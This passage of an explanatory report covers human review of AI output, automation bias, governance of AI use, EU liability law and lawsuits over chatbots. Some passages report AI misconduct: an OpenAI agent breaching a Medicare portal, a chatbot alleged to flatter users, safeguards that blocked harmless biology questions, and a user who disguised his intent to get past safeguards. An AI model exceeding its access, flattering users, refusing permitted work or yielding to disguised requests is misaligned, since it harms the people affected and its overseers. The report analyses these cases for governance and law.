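Their solution is to plant errors on purpose and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. Reviewers' effort then depends on the size of the bonus and how often the company plants errors, however good the AI becomes. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. The theory also assumes that reviewers weigh only pay against effort, while a doctor or lawyer may check carefully out of professional pride or fear of a lawsuit. But Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon suggesting that professional norms alone won't keep reviewers attentive when AI rarely fails. A company might even rationally prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

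Reviewers may also miss rare errors even when they are trying hard. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, because people who share a tendency to answer "no" often outvote the one who noticed something. A company that responds to missed errors by adding a second and third reviewer could therefore gain less than it expects.

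In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues raised the share of cancerous cells in the practice images, on which people received feedback, from 20% to 50%, while keeping the true share at 20%. People then missed fewer cancerous cells. They also missed fewer when they could give a probability instead of a yes or no. Checking prose is a different task from sorting cells, but the first result is another reason to think that planted errors would help, even for reviewers who need no bonus.

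### Whether human review catches model errors

Many companies depend on human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

Some of the best evidence on such review comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases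 fell by about 28 points.

All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, so training, the standard remedy for human-origin risk, did not prevent the problem. Without an untrained group, the trial can't show how much the training helped. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted it. An error rate of one in two is far above what most deployers would accept, so the trial is weak evidence of how often physicians would catch rare errors.

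Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest.

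People can also trust AI too little. In research by Alex Moehring and collaborators, radiologists with an AI tool did about as well as those without it, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* explains that the radiologists gave the tool's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also overlooked that they and the AI were often looking at the same information, so they counted some evidence twice.

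Human review works much better in some settings. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes up medical appointments, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This may be because clinicians who check notes of their own appointments can compare the draft with what they remember the patient saying. A physician who reads a suggested diagnosis has no known right answer to compare it with.

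A second reader can also catch some of the errors that the first one misses. In a pilot at NYU Langone Health covering 100 hospital admissions, junior doctors edited a smaller share of AI-written summaries than of physician-written ones. The senior doctors who read the summaries afterwards flagged more remaining inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

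*For the record* notes that missing information is especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what isn't there. AI reviewers share this weakness. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Combining AI reviewers therefore looks promising, although Litvak did not count false alarms, which would take up human reviewers' time.

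Warnings can make human review more effective. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a score based on ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial shows that a technical control can reduce over-reliance, which several frameworks treat as a human failing, though not which part of the warning helped.

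Review also takes time. In *For the record*, clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Customer answers are usually shorter, but at that speed the invented company would spend 750 hours a month reviewing its 10,000 drafts, or $27,000 at $36 an hour. Review would still be worthwhile, since the 200 errors would cost $80,000 without it. However, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than they would writing their own.

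A model's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one required 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%, possibly because the second system gave better signs of when it was likely to be wrong.

### When controls on use drive people away

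Strict controls on use can also backfire, as they did at FinCo, a global financial firm described in MIT CISR's March 2026 briefing. Van der Meulen and colleagues interviewed 17 of the firm's leaders. From late 2022, staff used unapproved tools to draft client messages and summarise reports, and executives feared data breaches. The firm responded with principles, an AI policy, review committees and its own secure chatbot, FinGPT.

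The policy took almost a year, involved hundreds of people and was out of date by the time the firm finished it. Regional committees considered low- and medium-risk proposals once a month, and a corporate committee considered high-risk ones once a quarter. One low-risk prototype that used no sensitive data waited six months for approval. FinGPT masked personal details, logged conversations and blocked outgoing internet traffic, but employees still needed permission from both the legal team and a committee to use it. Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, which spread more widely than before, and the board ordered a redesign.

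FinCo had treated careless use as a human-origin risk and responded with rules and approvals. FinGPT's masking, a technical control, could have made much of that use safer, but the approvals kept people from using it. The evidence is limited because it comes from the leaders of a single firm, and the briefing gives no figures for unapproved use. Vendors also pitched tools directly to business leaders, so slow approvals may not explain the whole increase.

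In the invented example, such a failure can outweigh the benefit of a control. Suppose the company cuts missed errors to 10%, but the new review is so slow that staff write a fifth of the answers with an unapproved, equally error-prone tool and send them unchecked. The 8,000 reviewed answers cause an expected loss of $6,400 and the 2,000 unchecked ones $16,000. The total, $22,400, is more than the expected loss under the weaker review. The stricter review increases the expected loss if more than one in six answers bypass it.

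Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend matching the amount of review to the risk. One highly regulated organisation they studied sends only high-risk projects to a full committee. Medium-risk projects can go ahead on platforms with built-in controls, and low-risk ones with approved tools. The organisation later rechecks whether a project has become riskier. Signs of too much governance include growing use of unapproved tools and longer waits for decisions, while more incidents and gaps in the audit trail suggest too little.

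### A sample risk-register entry

A risk register lists a company's risks and what the company is doing about them. If each entry has a single field for origin, people may choose the owner and controls to match it. The invented entry below, for the customer-service assistant, records causes, owner and controls separately. The head of customer service has no control over the model but owns the risk because they can change the review process or switch the assistant off.

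The company estimates the reviewers' miss rate by planting errors. If reviewers miss 50 of 200, the estimate is 25%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. With only 20 planted errors, the margin would be about 19 points, too wide to show whether a new model had made reviewers careless.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A customer receives a wrong answer about a refund, and the company has to pay compensation |
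| Contributing causes | The model invents refund terms; the search tool finds outdated policies; reviewers approve fluent drafts without opening the policy |
| Intent to harm | None known |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Controls, and who runs them | Test on 500 refund questions before each model update (IT); removal of expired policies from the search files (legal team); comparison of each draft with the current policy (reviewers) |
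| Expected loss | $20,000 a month, at a 2% error rate and a 25% miss rate |
| Check on reviewers | 200 planted errors a month, which the software removes before any answer reaches a customer |
| Dependence between controls | Reviewers may relax when the model improves, so the owner measures the miss rate again after every update |
| Reasons to reopen the entry | A miss rate above 35%; staff using unapproved tools; drafts waiting more than a day for review |

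## Responsibility and legal liability

The head of customer service owns the refund risk in the register, but that only means they have to manage it. Neither ownership nor the list of causes determines who must compensate a customer. If a reviewer approves a draft containing an invented refund term, the approval is one cause of the customer's loss, but whether the reviewer is at fault depends on what their job required and what they could realistically do. A reviewer with 15 seconds per draft has a good excuse, and the manager who set that pace may be at fault.

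Fault usually requires a duty to take care and a failure to meet it. A developer that took every reasonable precaution can therefore cause harm without being at fault. Strict liability, also called no-fault liability, can require someone to pay for harm without proof of fault. Classifying a risk as human-origin or model-origin does not establish whether anyone was at fault.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

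Under the EU's AI Act, the provider largely determines what counts as proper use. Article 3, as published by the European Commission, defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, technical documentation, advertisements and sales statements all count as evidence of that use. If a firm's small print rules out medical use of its writing assistant but its advert shows a nurse asking it about drug doses, the firm could hardly claim that a nurse who did the same had departed from the intended purpose.

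The EU AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. If a provider never advertised its system for medical use but nurses predictably try it anyway, their conduct is foreseeable misuse. The definition doesn't mention motive, so it covers a hurried nurse as well as a fraudster. DeepMind uses "misuse" only for cases where the user intends harm. A hiring manager who posts an AI-drafted job advert without reading it is probably not misusing the tool under the Act, because the tool is intended for drafting adverts. That could change if the provider's instructions required users to check each draft.

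The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. They must remove or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those that remain, and inform deployers. For example, if a provider expects busy recruiters to reject everyone with a low score without reading their applications, it must plan for that risk even if its instructions forbid the practice. It could hide each score until the recruiter has opened the application.

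This duty covers only risks that better design or information can reasonably reduce, so providers do not have to guarantee that nobody will misuse their systems. It is also unclear how rare a use must be before it stops being foreseeable. If one person in a million tries something and a chatbot has 100 million users, the provider should expect about 100 attempts. Almost any use of a popular chatbot is foreseeable in this statistical sense, so the scope of the duty would depend mostly on how "reasonably" is interpreted.

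### Provider and deployer duties in December 2026

The Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between providers and deployers according to what each can do. Providers must build systems that people can oversee, and must help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people with enough authority, monitor the system, and use suitable input data where they control it. Both therefore have duties related to over-reliance, which several frameworks assign to a single category.

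A deployer can also become a provider. A lawyer quoted in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* calls the rules on this a potential "massive time bomb". The article gives the example of an employee who uses Microsoft's Copilot to screen CVs after Microsoft has forbidden that use. The employer may then have changed the system's purpose, made it high-risk and taken on a provider's duties without noticing.

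The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the rules for the original provider in such cases. The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but must normally help the new one, for instance by disclosing known limitations and failure modes. It does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A ban in the terms of use can therefore relieve a provider of this duty, but it does not make the banned use unforeseeable.

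The Omnibus describes the high-risk requirements as addressing risks "inherent to AI systems", including bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attacks by third parties. TC260's framework also treats an outsider's attack as an inherent risk. This makes sense for assigning duties to providers, because a provider can strengthen a system against attackers even if it cannot control the attackers.

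Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and postponed them by 16 months for uses such as recruitment and by a year for regulated products. The transparency duties kept their original date of August 2, 2026, with a short grace period for marking content from older systems, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

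| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting the AI literacy of staff | Providers and deployers | February 2, 2025, in a weaker form since July 27, 2026 |
| Telling people that they are interacting with an AI | Providers | August 2, 2026 |
| Disclosing deepfakes | Deployers | August 2, 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it | Providers | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market before August 2 |
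| Not supplying or using AI for sexual images of people without their consent, or of children | Providers and deployers, under different tests | December 2, 2026 |
| Managing high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment | Providers and deployers | December 2, 2027 |
| Managing high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Providers and deployers | August 2, 2028 |

In December 2026, providers of recruitment software do not yet have to plan for foreseeable misuse under the high-risk rules. Other laws, such as anti-discrimination laws, still apply to them.

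### Liability for defective software

The AI Act mainly sets duties that authorities enforce, while the EU's revised Product Liability Directive concerns compensation. The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* explains that the injured person has to show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The recitals to the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) justify liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly.

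The revised rules apply to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December". Member states must also put the rules into national law by December 9, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Products that reached the market earlier stay under the old rules. Whether an updated version of an older chatbot falls under the new rules will probably depend on how much the update changes it.

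The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, the instructions, and the product's ability to keep learning after its release. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a chatbot is not defective merely because it hallucinates more than its newest competitor.

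Suppose the patient who got the wrong dose from a clinic's chatbot becomes seriously ill, and a court values the damage at €100,000. If a nurse should have checked the answer and didn't, the manufacturer is still liable to the patient for the full €100,000, because a third party's act or omission does not reduce its liability. National law may let the manufacturer recover some of the money from the clinic. If the patient ignored a clear warning, however, the court may reduce the award, for example to €70,000 if it puts the patient's share of the fault at 30%. The directive does not say how to calculate that share.

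The patient may also have a claim against the developer of the model. If one firm built the chatbot on another's defective model, both can be liable for the whole amount, and the patient can choose which to sue. The model developer can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the chatbot's design, such as an instruction to always give an exact dose. Whether the fault lay in the model or the surrounding system therefore matters much less to the patient than to the two firms.

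The patient does not always have to explain the technical fault. A court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the presumed fact is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. It can also avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though this would be hard to argue for hallucination, which is well known. If an update within the manufacturer's control introduced the fault, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that the original version was safe.

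The directive leaves out many of the harms in AI risk taxonomies. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. An applicant deterred by an AI-invented qualification would generally have no claim under it, nor would a lawyer fined for submitting AI-invented citations.

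### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over its chatbot ChatGPT. Their *First Amended Complaint* also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. It claims both strict product liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the strict liability claim is that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. The negligence claims concern what OpenAI did or failed to do, so the family could lose on one theory and still win on the other.

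OpenAI's response of November 25, 2025, denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Terms of Service*, the company added that, to the extent anything could count as a cause, the harm resulted at least in part from Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use".

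OpenAI also cited its terms of use, which prohibited asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company also argued that Raine had disguised his intentions to get past its safeguards. The family accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied to the misuse argument that Raine had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.

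"Unforeseeable" seems the hardest to defend of the five kinds of use in OpenAI's filing. OpenAI bans conversations about self-harm and trains its chatbot to offer help in them, so it evidently foresaw that they would happen. It can argue more convincingly that it could not reasonably have prevented this particular use, since a safeguard that responds to signs of distress may fail when someone presents a request as fiction. The 100 referrals to help could support either side, because they show that the safeguard often detected the danger, but the family can ask why the conversations were able to continue.

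OpenAI also relied on Section 230, a US law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post, according to the NBC News report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. This defence also raises the question of origin, because the more a chatbot's answers count as its maker's own product, the less they resemble something another person posted.

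The evidence is hard for outsiders to judge. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and said it had submitted the transcripts to the court under seal. It added in December that the family wanted only some of them to stay sealed.

California's courts have combined the pretrial work on the case with that on other suits over GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. The combined proceeding was still at an early stage on August 4, 2026, when a San Francisco judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

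OpenAI makes a related argument in a case where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Most taxonomies would classify the shooting as malicious use, but that label would not show whether the conversations contained warning signs that a careful company should have acted on.

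### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. X focused on the people making the requests, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

Regulators focused on X. On January 12, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into whether X had met its duties to protect people from illegal content. The European Commission opened one on January 26 into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features in the EU. Opening an investigation does not establish that a company broke the law.

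X and the regulators could both be right about the facts, because a user asked for each image and the company supplied the tool that made it in seconds. In mid-January, X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This suggests the company could have prevented at least some of the images, though not necessarily all of them.

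The EU's ban, in force since December 2, 2026, applies different tests to providers and deployers. A provider breaks it by supplying a system intended to make such images. A provider also breaks it by supplying a system that lacks reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse, if the system's design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification. Possible safeguards include filters, training the model to refuse, and ways to report abuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images, so making them accidentally does not break it.

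A tool like Grok could therefore be illegal to supply even if its maker never wanted anyone to create such images. The ban probably does not cover most people who would use the tool to make them, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. Someone who makes a fake nude image of a classmate at home would have to be held responsible under other laws, such as criminal law. The Act's focus on the provider therefore does not imply that the user is innocent.

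### Harm that no user intended

The concept of foreseeable misuse is less helpful when nobody has misused the system. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, although no user intended the harm. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), the government did not learn of the breach until September, and the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

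The breach could be labelled model-origin, but OpenAI might still be at fault if it gave the agent too much access or supervised it badly. The delay needs a separate explanation, because if the company knew about the breach in June, people there chose to stay silent, whatever caused the agent to act.

The SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The bill was not law as of December 4, 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

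The proposal would spare victims from having to find a careless employee or a malicious user. Developers could object that they would be paying for other people's mistakes. Suppose a hospital gives an agent unrestricted access to its network despite the developer's warnings, and the agent damages a supplier's records. Neither the developer nor the hospital intended the damage, but the hospital was better placed to prevent it. The fairness of the rule would depend on whether the developer could recover part of the cost from the hospital.

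### Do human-origin labels shift blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people near an automated system can take the blame for failures over which they had little control. She named the idea after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest person. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. "Pilot error" is only a partial explanation, because automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude.

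The same could happen to the reviewer with 15 seconds per draft. If the company records each missed error as human-origin, its managers can retrain or dismiss reviewers without changing the pace. The developer benefits too, since its model's errors appear in the records as failures of review. The human-origin label is especially convenient for a company that writes its own terms of use, because it can forbid every risky use and then attribute any resulting harm to misuse.

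One reply is that people who had real control sometimes deserve the blame. Lawyers can easily check citations, and the courts that punished them for invented ones were enforcing a duty that long predates chatbots. Elish's argument concerns people with limited control, so it applies poorly to these lawyers. It applies better to the physicians who scored worse after seeing deliberately wrong recommendations, since even a 20-hour course had not protected them.

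"Human-origin" need not mean the user. It could equally mean the manager who set the pace or the engineers who released the model. But this broader meaning helps assign responsibility only if the record names those people. The nearest person is usually the easiest to identify, so people filling in a form with a single box for "human error" will tend to name the reviewer.

Under the Product Liability Directive, manufacturers cannot use contract terms to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person. A clause telling users not to rely on a chatbot's answers would not by itself defeat a claim, though a court could consider it as a warning when deciding what safety people were entitled to expect.

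### Do model-origin labels excuse users?

One concern about blaming the model is that it lets careless and malicious users avoid responsibility. A lawyer can say that the AI invented a case he cited, and a man who makes fake nude images can say that the tool allowed it. If developers always had to pay for the harm, users would also have less reason to be careful. Developers might respond by blocking many harmless requests, as Anthropic's safeguards did with biology questions before the company loosened them.

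One party's criminal guilt does not reduce another's. The worry that holding the maker responsible makes the user less responsible treats responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided between them. If a shop illegally sells a gun to a man who tells the clerk that he plans a murder, and he commits it, the shop's offence does not make him less guilty of murder. X's users could likewise be guilty of making illegal images even if X was at fault for supplying the tool.

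Compensation is different because a victim should not be compensated twice for the same loss. Someone has to bear that loss, and who bears it affects how people behave. The directive partly addresses this by letting courts reduce an award when the injured person was at fault, which gives users a financial reason to take care. It is less helpful when the wrongdoer is a third party. A manufacturer whose defective product helped a criminal injure someone may have to pay in full and then try to recover the money from the criminal, who may be untraceable or unable to pay.

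Manufacturers can fairly object that this makes them pay for a crime they did not commit. The usual reply is that the victim did not commit it either, and that a manufacturer can spread the cost over all its customers through prices or insurance. That reply is persuasive when the product was defective but much weaker when a criminal misused a sound product, which is why a court must still find a defect before a manufacturer owes anything under the directive.
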